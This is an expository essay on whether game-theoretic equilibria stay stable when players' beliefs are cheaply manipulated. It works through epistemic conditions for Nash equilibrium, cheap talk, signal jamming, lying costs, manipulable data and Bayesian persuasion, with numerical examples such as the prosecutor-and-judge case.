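# Does game-theoretic stability survive when players' beliefs can be cheaply manipulated?

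## What an equilibrium asks players to believe

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome of each person's choice depends on what others choose. A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and payoffs, which are numbers showing how much each player values every combination of actions. The best-known concept in the field, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Theorists who use it to predict behaviour usually assume that players hold roughly accurate beliefs about the game and about each other. A manipulator is anyone who tries to shape those beliefs, with or without an AI system to write the messages. Where manipulation is cheap, the assumption becomes doubtful, and it matters exactly which beliefs an equilibrium depends on.

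In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had volunteers at the University of Manchester play a small game that shows this in numbers. Two players, say Ann and Bob, choose Red or Blue at the same time. Bob's payoffs mirror Ann's, which are listed below in points convertible to cash.

| | Bob chooses Red | Bob chooses Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses Red | 1000 | 0 |
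| Ann chooses Blue | 800 | 800 |

Both Red–Red and Blue–Blue are Nash equilibria, and both players prefer Red–Red. But if Ann thinks Bob will choose Red with probability p, Red earns her 1000p on average while Blue earns her 800 for certain, so Red is worth choosing only if p is at least 0.8. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant action is the one that is best when the other player is equally likely to choose either. Here that action is Blue, because Red would earn only 500 on average. Bob has the same payoffs, so Ann's estimate of p depends on what she thinks he expects her to do.

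This is a coordination game, meaning that an action becomes more attractive the more others take it. The book *The Stag Hunt* points out that what is rational for one player in such a game depends on what that player expects of the other, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the Manchester sessions, pairs who could not communicate reached Red–Red 2% of the time, while pairs who first exchanged non-binding statements of intent reached it 70% of the time. The payoffs were identical in both conditions, so the messages must have worked by changing what players believed about each other.

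### What rationality alone settles

In this literature, a rational player maximizes expected payoff given their beliefs, however odd those beliefs are. An action that does so is a best response to those beliefs. To find the rationalizable actions, we first remove every action that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. We then remove every action that is not a best response to any belief about the others' remaining actions, and repeat this step until no more actions can be removed. The actions left are rationalizable.

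The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) works through a game in which Ann and Bob have three actions each. One of Bob's actions is worse for him than another whatever Ann does, so it can be ruled out. One of Ann's actions is then worse for her than another against everything Bob might still do, so it can be ruled out too. That leaves two actions each and four combinations, only two of which are Nash equilibria. Assuming that the players are rational, and that everyone believes everyone is rational, doesn't narrow the outcome any further. In the Red–Blue game, the same assumptions rule out nothing, because each action is a best response to some belief. Ann can choose Red and Bob Blue without either being irrational, though one of them is wrong about the other.

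So an equilibrium requires more than rationality, and explaining what else it requires takes three terms. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, even if some people don't know that the others know it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A higher-order belief is a belief about other people's beliefs, including their beliefs about what others believe.

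### The Aumann–Brandenburger theorems

Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) gives the standard account of which conditions are sufficient for a Nash equilibrium. It begins with an observation that nearly restates the definition. If every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, even if no player knows anything about what the others know.

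However, players seldom know each other's choices outright. They have conjectures, which are probability distributions over what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A shows that if two players' payoffs, rationality and conjectures are all mutual knowledge, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Here, to "know" something means to assign it probability 1. Equilibrium between two players therefore doesn't require common knowledge, although many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had earlier written as if it did.

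The proof uses two conjectures, Ann's about Bob (φ) and Bob's about Ann (ψ). Bob is certain of Ann's payoffs, certain that she is rational and certain that her conjecture is φ. A rational Ann with those payoffs and that conjecture plays only best responses to φ, so ψ gives positive probability only to those actions. By the same argument, φ gives positive probability only to Bob's best responses to ψ. If we read ψ as a strategy for Ann and φ as a strategy for Bob, the two form a Nash equilibrium, because each puts weight only on best responses to the other.

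The theorem is about conjectures, and players' actions can still differ from them. Suppose Ann and Bob each think the other will choose Red with probability exactly 0.8, and each knows that the other thinks so. These conjectures form an equilibrium, but because both players are indifferent between Red and Blue, Ann could still choose Red while Bob chooses Blue.

With three or more players, Theorem B also requires that the conjectures be common knowledge and that the players have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they received different information. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge. Then all players hold the same conjecture about any given player, and the conjectures form an equilibrium.

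One of the paper's counterexamples shows why such strong assumptions are needed. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails; Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take 2 points for certain or take a gamble that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, Ann and Bob each show heads half the time, so the gamble is worth 1.5 to Matt and he declines it. Aumann and Brandenburger then construct beliefs under which Matt still thinks each coin is equally likely to show either face, but thinks the two will match three times in four. The gamble is now worth 2.25, so he takes it. In this construction, the players' rationality is common knowledge, they share a prior, and everyone knows each player's conjecture, but the conjectures are not common knowledge. A second construction makes the conjectures common knowledge but drops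 the common prior, and Matt gambles again. A manipulator could therefore change what Matt does by giving him a false idea of how Ann's and Bob's choices are connected, even if his opinion of each player stays correct.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can "blunder" into an equilibrium, in Aumann and Brandenburger's word, while knowing very little, so a manipulator who destroys mutual knowledge removes the guarantee of equilibrium but may not change anyone's behaviour. The conditions can also be weakened. Aumann and Brandenburger showed by example that none of them can simply be dropped, but Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, still derived Nash equilibrium from conditions on only some pairs of players, without mutual belief in rationality. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) lists two further papers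 that relax the common-knowledge assumptions somewhat. However, the 1995 conditions are stronger than they appear in games with complete information, where they already imply common knowledge of rationality, according to Polak (1997) in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*.

None of this explains how players come to know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who has seen the same statistics on customers' bargaining as the salesman. She knows what he expects of her, though he may not know that she knows. They put little weight on the example, but it suggests a weak point, since anyone who can alter the statistics can alter both parties' expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long-running objection that correct beliefs about others' choices are hard to reconcile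 with everyone choosing at once, and a reply that shared history or culture can supply those beliefs, particularly in coordination games. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asks whether players could arrive at a common prior by reasoning alone. He proves that mutual knowledge of rationality and mutual knowledge of correct beliefs are not always consistent, although they are in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If reasoning cannot supply the shared beliefs, they must come from outside sources, which a manipulator can influence.

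### Three senses of stability

People who call an equilibrium stable may mean any of three things, and manipulation bears differently on each.

An equilibrium is **self-enforcing** if no player, given their beliefs, wants to deviate. Red–Red passes this test as long as each player is at least 80% confident that the other will choose Red. A variant of the Manchester game shows how much depends on those beliefs. In the variant, choosing Blue pays 900 if the other player chooses Red and 700 if not, so even a player who means to choose Blue wants the other to choose Red, and will say whatever makes that more likely. Robert Aumann had argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that announcements in such a game carry no information. When both players announced Red, both then chose it 137 times out of 148 in the original game but 32 times out of 130 in the variant, although Red–Red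 is a Nash equilibrium in both. The variant also requires more confidence (87.5%, by the same calculation as before), which may account for part of the gap. Clark and colleagues attribute the difference to credibility, noting that play was similar in the two games when nobody could send messages. But players chose Red so rarely in either game without messages that this comparison could hardly have revealed much.

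An equilibrium is **robust to beliefs** if small errors in players' beliefs do not change play much. If Ann starts out certain that Bob will choose Red, lowering her confidence to 85% does not change her choice, but lowering it to 79% switches her to Blue. This margin applies only to her belief about Bob's action. Small errors about what others believe can change play far more, because players with almost common knowledge may act very differently from players with common knowledge.

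In the third sense, an equilibrium is **dynamically stable** if learning players return to it after a disturbance. Nash gave two interpretations of equilibrium. In the first, which Streb (2015) calls rational in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, players who know the structure of the game use the solution to predict what will happen. In the second, the "mass-action" interpretation quoted in *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, players need neither full knowledge of the game nor complex reasoning, only experience of which choices earn more. A third Manchester game gives an idea of how such learning works. Red is worthwhile in this game only if at least 75% of the other players choose it. Half the players chose Red in the first round, and nobody did after the sixth. Red–Red is an equilibrium of the game, and a population that started with 90% choosing Red would presumably have moved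 towards it. A manipulator need only push such learners across the 75% threshold once, and their own experience will keep moving them in that direction.

### The game as it is and the game as players see it

Hypergame theory drops the assumption, kept so far, that Ann and Bob know what game they are playing. In *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) describe each player as having a "perceptual game", which may be wrong about who is playing, which actions are available or what the others want. In their example, two players play rock-paper-scissors, but one does not realize that scissors is an option. The theory also allows for nesting, so players may be unaware that their views differ, or may be aware of it and model each other's view. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) uses a similar scheme, with one "actual game" and a separate subjective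 game for every player.

Whether an outcome counts as an equilibrium then depends on the definition. Suppose a manipulator persuades Ann that Red pays 1000 whatever Bob does, and persuades Bob that Red–Red pays only 700. Each assumes that the other sees the same payoffs. Ann chooses Red, Bob chooses Blue, and Ann gets nothing. *Noisy Games* (2023) would class this as a "natural misinformed equilibrium", in which each player plays an equilibrium strategy of their own mistaken game. At least one always exists, and the paper treats it as the expected outcome when the game is played only once. A hypergame Nash equilibrium, as Trencsenyi and colleagues define it, is stricter because the same combination of actions must be an equilibrium in every player's subjective game, and no combination meets that condition for Ann and Bob.

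The Aumann–Brandenburger theorems exclude such cases to some extent, since Ann is wrong about Bob's payoffs. But to avoid difficulties about players who do not know their own payoffs, Aumann and Brandenburger suggest reading a payoff as what the player expects to receive, which may differ from what the player actually gets. On that reading, a manipulator can convince both players that Red–Red pays 700, and let each know that the other is convinced, without violating any of the conditions. The theorem still holds and the players still reach an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium of the game they believe they are playing.

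A manipulator has five kinds of belief to work on. The examples are false messages that Ann might receive in the Red–Blue game.

| What the belief is about | A false message to Ann |
|---|---|
| The state of the world | "The organizers are short of money and may not honour Red." |
| Her own payoffs | "Red–Red pays you 700." |
| Others' payoffs | "Bob gets a bonus for choosing Blue." |
| Others' conduct | "Bob has chosen Blue in every round so far." |
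| Others' beliefs | "Bob has heard that you will choose Blue." |

The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. John Harsanyi, who founded the study of games with incomplete information, held that all uncertainty about a game's structure reduces to uncertainty about payoffs, which would merge the first three rows. The last row is unusual because its message contains no false claim about the game or about what Bob wants, and Bob need never hear of it. Ann works out that if Bob expects her to choose Blue, he will choose it too, so she chooses Blue to protect herself.

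The outcome also depends on who else hears the message. If Ann and Bob are told in each other's presence that everyone is choosing Blue, both switch and the prediction comes true. Blue–Blue is a Nash equilibrium in which their beliefs are correct, but each gets 200 points less than at Red–Red. If only Ann hears the message, she switches while Bob keeps choosing Red, and the result is not an equilibrium.

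"Cheap" can also mean several things. It can mean a low cost per message, which lets a manipulator try many versions and repeat whichever works. It can mean wide reach, which lets the manipulator address a whole population at once or tell each member a different story. The Red–Blue game suggests that these two approaches would have quite different results. It can even mean a low risk of detection, which has little to do with price. A message that is free to send may still achieve nothing if Ann knows that it comes from someone who profits when she chooses Blue.

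## The view that players see manipulation coming and discount it

Suppose someone earns a commission whenever Ann chooses Blue, and tells her that Bob has chosen Blue in every round so far. If Ann knows about the commission, she knows she would have heard the same thing whatever Bob had done. By Bayes' rule, a message that is equally likely to arrive whether or not it is true should not change her belief. If she was 90% confident that Bob would choose Red, she still is, and Red–Red remains self-enforcing.

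The argument that equilibrium survives manipulation generalizes this example. A rational listener works out which messages a speaker with given motives would send in each situation, and corrects for them. In an equilibrium of a communication game, the manipulator's messages are a best response to the listener's reactions, and the listener interprets them by Bayes' rule, knowing the manipulator's strategy. She may be wrong on any one occasion, but her estimates are right on average, so no manipulator can push them steadily in one direction. Making messages easier to send doesn't change this, because a listener who knows how easy they are to send allows for that too. It does change how much she learns and how much the manipulator spends.

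### Cheap talk

Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gave the standard model, in which a better-informed manipulator sends a message and a listener then takes an action that affects them both. The model always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are uninformative and the listener ignores them. The listener loses nothing by ignoring such messages, and the manipulator has no reason to make them informative when they will be ignored anyway.

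People can credibly communicate more when their interests are close. Suppose a department head knows how much money a project needs, a number t that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A finance officer wants to grant exactly t, the head wants t + b, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the grant and the amount that side wants. If b is 0.05 and the project needs 0.30, the head wants 0.35 and would ask for that if the officer believed exact figures. If the officer then subtracted 0.05 from each request, the head would ask for 0.40 instead. A larger request carries no penalty, so the requests would keep escalating and exact figures cannot be credible.

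Crawford and Sobel showed that the manipulator instead divides the range into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. The officer grants the midpoint of the reported interval. At a boundary t between two intervals, the head must be indifferent between the two reports, so the grant he wants there, t + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one length M, the halfway point is t + (M − L)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives M = L + 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

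With b at 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the one before. Three intervals fill the range, with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four would not fit, since the differences alone would add up to 1.2. The officer grants about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, depending on whether the head reports a low, middling or high need. A head who needs 0.40 and wants 0.45 gets only 0.30 by telling the truth. He still does so because the three categories don't let him exaggerate slightly, and reporting a high need would bring him 0.73, which is further from what he wants.

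In this equilibrium, the officer's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 under babbling. The head also loses from her suspicion, since his average loss is about 0.018 but would be 0.0025 if he could commit to reporting exact figures and be believed. Once the bias reaches 1/4, no equilibrium with two or more intervals exists, and only babbling is left.

*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, leaving the theorem intact. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) describes the outcome as hiding information without misinforming. It contrasts this with Bayesian persuasion, in which the manipulator commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal and may do better by deliberately sending the same message in both true and false cases.

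### Signal jamming

A manipulator can also shape beliefs through its actions. Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986) considers a new firm that is unsure how profitable it will be and looks at its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market. An established rival lowers that profit to interfere with the inference. The rival's own characteristics are common knowledge, so it has nothing to reveal about itself. Bengt Holmström had already modelled the labour market in this way.

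In a simple version, the listener sees a signal equal to the manipulator's true quality, plus random noise, plus an exaggeration e. Exaggerating reduces the manipulator's payoff by k·e²/2, so manipulation is easier when k is smaller. Each one-unit rise in the signal raises the listener's estimate of his quality by w, which is closer to 0 when the signal is noisier. If each unit of her estimate is worth 1 to him, his net gain from exaggerating is w·e − k·e²/2, which is largest at e = w/k. The listener can calculate this too, so she subtracts w/k from the signal and recovers exactly the signal she would have seen without exaggeration.

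With w at 0.5 and k at 1, the manipulator exaggerates by 0.5 and spends 0.125. The listener subtracts the 0.5 and isn't fooled, but she would subtract it even if he were honest. Honesty would therefore save him 0.125 but lower her estimate of him by 0.25. His spending is w²/(2k), so in this model he wastes more on manipulation when it is cheaper. If it becomes ten times cheaper, he exaggerates by 5 and spends 1.25.

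Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, used the same logic against the economist Michael Jensen's argument that managers who care about their share price will not sacrifice long-term value for current earnings, since investors would see through it. In Stein's model, investors do see through it. Managers boost this year's earnings by giving up investments that outsiders cannot observe, such as extra attention to clients, and investors correctly discount the earnings. Managers still inflate earnings because investors would discount honest earnings just as much. Everyone would prefer that managers not inflate earnings and investors not discount them, but then a manager could gain by inflating, so this is not an equilibrium. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

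Stein's formula indicates how large the waste can be. Suppose shareholders require a return of 10%, managers sell 2% of their shares each year, and an extra dollar of earnings today raises the market's forecast of each future year's earnings by 50 cents. Managers will then reject any unobserved investment that returns less than about 23%. The distortion is milder when current earnings are a poor guide to the future, as at many start-ups. He acknowledges that the theory is hard to test directly, because managers are most likely to cut the investments that accounts do not show.

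### When lying has a price

Talk often carries a cost and has a more limited range than the signal in the jamming model. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a cost that rises with the distance between the claim and the truth. This cost may be a penalty if an audit exposes the lie, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. In equilibrium, almost every speaker exaggerates and the listener discounts what she hears. A speaker who told the literal truth would seem worse than he is, because she would discount his claim too. Kartik's example is stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations when their firms do business with the companies they rate.

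How much the listener learns depends on whether claims have an upper limit. Kartik reports an earlier result, proved with Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, that without a limit there is an equilibrium in which the listener can infer the truth exactly, however small the cost of lying. Suppose a head in the budget example bears a cost of k times the square of his overstatement. With no limit on requests, in this equilibrium he overstates by b/k, which is 0.05 when k is 1 and 0.5 when k is 0.1. The officer subtracts this amount from the request, much as in signal jamming.

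If requests cannot exceed 1, a head who needs 0.9 has no room to overstate by 0.5. Kartik proves that full revelation is then impossible. In the equilibria he studies, heads with low needs still reveal them through inflated claims, but those with high needs all claim the maximum, and the officer can tell them apart only coarsely, if at all. Solving his equation for the budget example puts the cutoff between the two groups at no more than 0.95 when k is 1, 0.57 when k is 0.1, and 0.09 when k is 0.01. As k approaches zero, no one's claim reveals their exact needs, and the officer learns no more than she would from cheap talk. So when requests are capped, the officer learns less as lying gets easier, even though she knows exactly how everyone lies.

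Credulous listeners can have the same effect as a lying cost. Kartik shows that if a fraction q of listeners take every claim at face value, the manipulator behaves as if lying carried a cost of intensity q/(1 − q), or about 0.11 when one listener in ten is credulous. A department head who wants 0.35 will hesitate to ask for 0.90 if the officer might grant it. The credulous listeners are misled, but they partly protect the sceptical ones. This protection fails when the manipulator wants the highest possible rating whatever the truth, because credulous listeners then give him another reason to claim the maximum.

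### Imperfect lie detection

The listener may also have evidence of whether a message is a lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models a listener who must guess which of two possibilities is true, a manipulator who wants him to guess wrong, and a detector that raises an alarm more often for lies than for true messages. One of its examples is the honeypot, a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract attackers, so the defender is the manipulator and the attacker is the listener. Suppose 30% of the machines on a network are decoys, and the attacker's detector flags 80% of decoys and 10% of ordinary machines. If all the decoys pose as ordinary machines, the attacker learns nothing from how a machine presents itself, but he should put the probability that it is a decoy at 77% after an alarm and 9% without one.

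Once a detector is good enough for the listener to act on its alarms, sending the same message in every case may no longer be the manipulator's best response. Pawlick and colleagues find that accurate detectors eliminate some of the equilibria in which the manipulator does this, leaving others in which the manipulator is honest part of the time. Detectors tuned to catch as many lies as possible encourage more honesty than detectors tuned to avoid false alarms. But no equilibrium fully reveals the truth, and in the paper's numerical results the manipulator sometimes gains from a highly accurate detector.

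In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) model a speaker whose payoff falls when he lies and a listener who can investigate. They divide the possible truths into an "undeceivable" region, where the listener learns the exact value, and a "deceivable" region, where she knows only the range and can collect noisy evidence about where in it the truth lies. Even in the deceivable region, she makes the best guess her information allows. "Deceivable" therefore means that she is uncertain, not that she believes something false.

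### When the listener does not know the manipulator

Discounting depends on the listener knowing a good deal about the manipulator. Kartik assumes that everything except the truth of the matter is common knowledge, as do Zhang and Zhu. In the signal-jamming example, the listener subtracts the right amount only if she knows k. Suppose that manipulation has become ten times cheaper and she hasn't noticed. She expects an exaggeration of 0.5, but the manipulator exaggerates by 5. With w at 0.5, her estimate is 2.25 too high. She is deceived even though she is rational and knows that he is exaggerating.

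The most serious objection to this view is that it exempts players' beliefs about the manipulator from manipulation, even though it is supposed to show that equilibrium survives when beliefs are easy to manipulate. A company that posts reviews while posing as satisfied customers is manipulating beliefs about who wrote them. If Ann thinks the person telling her about Bob is a neutral bystander, she will not take the commission into account.

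Defenders of the view can reply that Ann needn't know for certain what the manipulator wants or how difficult manipulation is for them. If she has accurate probabilities for both, she can subtract the average exaggeration and be right on average. But some people exaggerate more than others, and she can't tell which ones do. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this problem with a model in which people differ in their natural action, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, meaning how easily they can inflate that action. A high signal may come from someone whose natural action is high or from someone who is good at gaming. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

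*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a version of this view simple enough to compute. The signal is x = η + mβγ, where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m measures how easy manipulation is, and β is the weight the listener puts on the signal. If everyone had the same γ, the signal would fully reveal η. In the paper's numerical example, η and γ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. When m = 1, the equilibrium weight β is about 0.68. The table extends the example to easier manipulation and lists spending for a person with a gaming ability of 1.

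| Ease of manipulation (m) | Weight on the signal (β) | Share of the variation in natural actions that the signal explains | Spending on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 68% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.15 |

If everyone had a gaming ability of 1 and the listener knew it, she would give the signal full weight in every row, and spending would rise from 0.5 in the first row to 15 in the last. When gaming ability is private, spending soon levels off and then falls, because the listener gives the signal less and less weight. The damage from cheap manipulation is then almost entirely lost information.

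The table also suggests that making manipulation harder without eliminating it can increase spending on it. When m falls from 10 to 2, spending rises from 0.20 to 0.25, because the listener trusts the signal more, which makes it more worthwhile to fake. Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find this effect when evaluations set prices, such as wages or credit terms, and gaming accounts for most of the variation in the metric. In their model, it never occurs when evaluations only rank people for a fixed number of places.

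A listener who can commit to a policy can recover some of the information. Frankel and Kartik show that she should give the data less weight than will seem right once she has them, because the lower weight discourages gaming. In the example with m at 1, the best weight is about 0.59, which cuts her average squared error from about 0.32 to 0.29. The error would be 1 if she ignored the signal. The policy is hard to keep because, given how people behave under the lower weight, she would do better afterwards to use 0.74, and a bank that ignored useful credit data would lose out to competitors that used it.

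A decision-maker could also try to measure how hard manipulation is for the people she judges. The experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) estimated how hard it was for participants to change the behaviour that an algorithm observed, and compared a standard algorithm's decisions with those of one that took this difficulty into account. This answers part of the objection where a decision-maker can run trials on the people being judged. It helps less against an anonymous manipulator, or when manipulation is getting easier so quickly that an estimate is soon out of date.

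Lost information can also change which equilibrium players reach. The Manchester pairs seldom reached Red–Red unless they could first exchange statements of intent. If Ann and Bob both knew that anyone could forge such statements with no effort, they would be right to ignore them, and would in effect be playing without messages. Most pairs would then presumably settle on the less rewarding Blue–Blue, even though no forgery had deceived anyone.

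## The view that informed players can still be steered

A listener who allows for a manipulator's motives can hold beliefs that are right on average and still be led to act as the manipulator wishes, because many decisions depend only on whether a belief passes a threshold. Ann switches from Red to Blue when her confidence in Bob drops below 80%, whether to 79% or to zero. A manipulator who controls what she learns can try to keep her confidence just below 80% as often as possible.

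In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much such a manipulator can gain. In their model, he commits to a rule for producing signals, such as a test or an investigation, rather than sending messages about something he already knows. The listener sees both the rule and the result, knows that he designed the rule for his own benefit, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

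### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both start out believing the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report everything he finds.

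The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty if the investigation always uncovers the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this investigation incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60.

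| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants with incriminating results are guilty, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts them all. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

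The prosecutor cannot do better. If the investigation cleared some guilty defendants, he could win more convictions by having it incriminate them instead. If the judge were more than 50% sure when she convicted, he could have the investigation incriminate a few more innocent people without changing her decision.

The judge decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so she gains nothing from this. She doesn't lose anything either, because a rational person deciding alone can always ignore information that doesn't help. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, the audience is probably not fully rational.

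### The limit on persuasion

Bayes plausibility requires that a Bayesian's beliefs after a signal average out to the belief held before it. The judge's belief ends up at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages to the prior of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian reasoning imposes no other restriction, so for any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior, some signal produces it.

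This means the manipulator can find his best payoff from a graph of his expected payoff against the listener's belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. If a signal leads to one of two beliefs, his average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the corresponding points on the graph. His highest possible average payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the graph's concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never passes below the graph. The prosecutor's envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, and then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

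If the listener acts once her belief reaches a threshold t, and her prior p is below it, a manipulator can get her to act with probability at most p/t. If 30% of defendants were guilty, a judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of all defendants. If only 1% were guilty and she required 50% certainty, she would convict at most 2%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a manipulator gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same players, including cheap talk and games in which lying is costly. So the envelope caps what a manipulator can achieve with a Bayesian listener who shares his prior and understands how he produces his signals. Because the cap already assumes that every signal is free, making messages easier to send may help a manipulator get closer to it but cannot take him past it.

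Manipulators sometimes do best by revealing the whole truth. In another of the paper's examples, a lobbyist funds a study to influence a politician who wants the best policy for society. If the lobbyist's preferred policy depends strongly enough on the facts, he does best to commission a fully revealing study, and if it depends on them only weakly, he does best to commission none. A partly informative study is among his best choices only in the borderline case where all studies serve him equally well. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, so Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that their example gets the payoffs wrong.

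### Several players

When players care about each other's actions, they can learn from a signal about both the state of the world and what the others are likely to do. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) characterizes every outcome that signals can produce in such games.

Their method treats the manipulator as someone who privately recommends an action to each player. He commits to a rule σ, which gives the probability of each combination of recommendations in each state θ. The rule is obedient if every player, knowing the rule and her own recommendation, does best to follow it. If players have no information of their own, obedience requires that for every player i, every action aᵢ that the rule might recommend to her and every alternative a′ᵢ,

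Σ ψ(θ) · σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over all states θ and all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. Here ψ(θ) is the prior probability of the state, and uᵢ is the player's payoff. The bracketed term is her gain from following the recommendation instead of switching. The inequality weights that gain by how likely each situation is to arise together with her recommendation. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint pattern of states and actions that satisfies obedience.

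The set of these equilibria contains every outcome that a manipulator can reach through information alone. An information structure is a rule that determines which signals each player receives in each state. Given any such structure and any equilibrium of the resulting game, each signal can be replaced with a recommendation to take the action it led to. A player may then know less, because several signals may have led to the same action. But that action was a best response to each of those signals, so it is still a best response when she can't tell them apart. Conversely, any obedient rule is itself an information structure, and following its recommendations is an equilibrium.

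Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, illustrate this with a government that wants firms to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. Investing has a payoff of 0.55 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and not investing has a payoff of 0. An uninformed firm would not invest. Suppose the government always recommends investment in the good state and recommends it with probability p in the bad state. A single firm will follow that recommendation only if ½ × 0.55 − ½ × p ≥ 0, so p can be at most 0.55. At that maximum, the firm invests 77.5% of the time.

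Now suppose there are two firms, and each earns an extra 0.1 if both invest. If r is the probability that the government recommends investment to both in the bad state, obedience becomes

½ × 0.55 − ½ × p + ½ × (1 + r) × 0.1 ≥ 0.

A larger r makes this condition easier to satisfy, so the government should send both firms the same recommendation, which lets it raise p to 0.72. If investing together instead lowers each firm's payoff by 0.1, as in a crowded market, the last term turns negative and the government should keep r at zero, never encouraging both firms at once in the bad state. Then p can reach 0.45, compared with 0.41 if its recommendations were public. A firm that receives a private recommendation to invest doesn't know whether the state is good or whether the other firm is investing.

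Sending everyone the same message therefore suits coordination games, while sending each player a different one suits games in which players get in each other's way. Bergemann and Morris add that a manipulator who cares directly about whether players' actions match may choose differently.

Information that players already have limits how far the government can steer them. Suppose a single firm has its own signal about the state, which is correct 80% of the time. Acting on that signal alone, it would invest in the bad state 20% of the time. The government can raise this only to 31%, compared with 55% for a firm with no signal. A signal that was correct only 60% of the time would not limit the government at all, because it would be too weak to change what the firm does by default. The 2016 paper shows that, in general, giving players more information shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria.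 The firm in these examples is already as suspicious as a rational firm can be, yet the government can still steer it, and evidence from a source the government doesn't control protects the firm more than suspicion does.

### What happens without commitment

The prosecutor's success depends on the judge knowing that he cannot alter the result. If he could secretly replace an unfavourable result, he always would, and she would learn nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that such a commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure, where researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling anyone, or where the listener sees the test herself, as with trial software. They also show that a manipulator can be allowed to withhold results without changing the outcome, as long as the listener can verify whatever he does report.

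*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* treats commitment as a matter of degree. In its example, a central bank publishes either its official report or, with some probability, whatever message a political leader prefers, and the firm that reads it cannot tell which. In the prosecutor's case, suppose the official result reaches the judge with probability c, and otherwise the prosecutor substitutes one that points to guilt. If c is 0.8, the prosecutor can design the official investigation to incriminate two in seven innocent defendants. With the substitutions included, three in seven innocent defendants look guilty, as before, and the judge still convicts 60% of all defendants.

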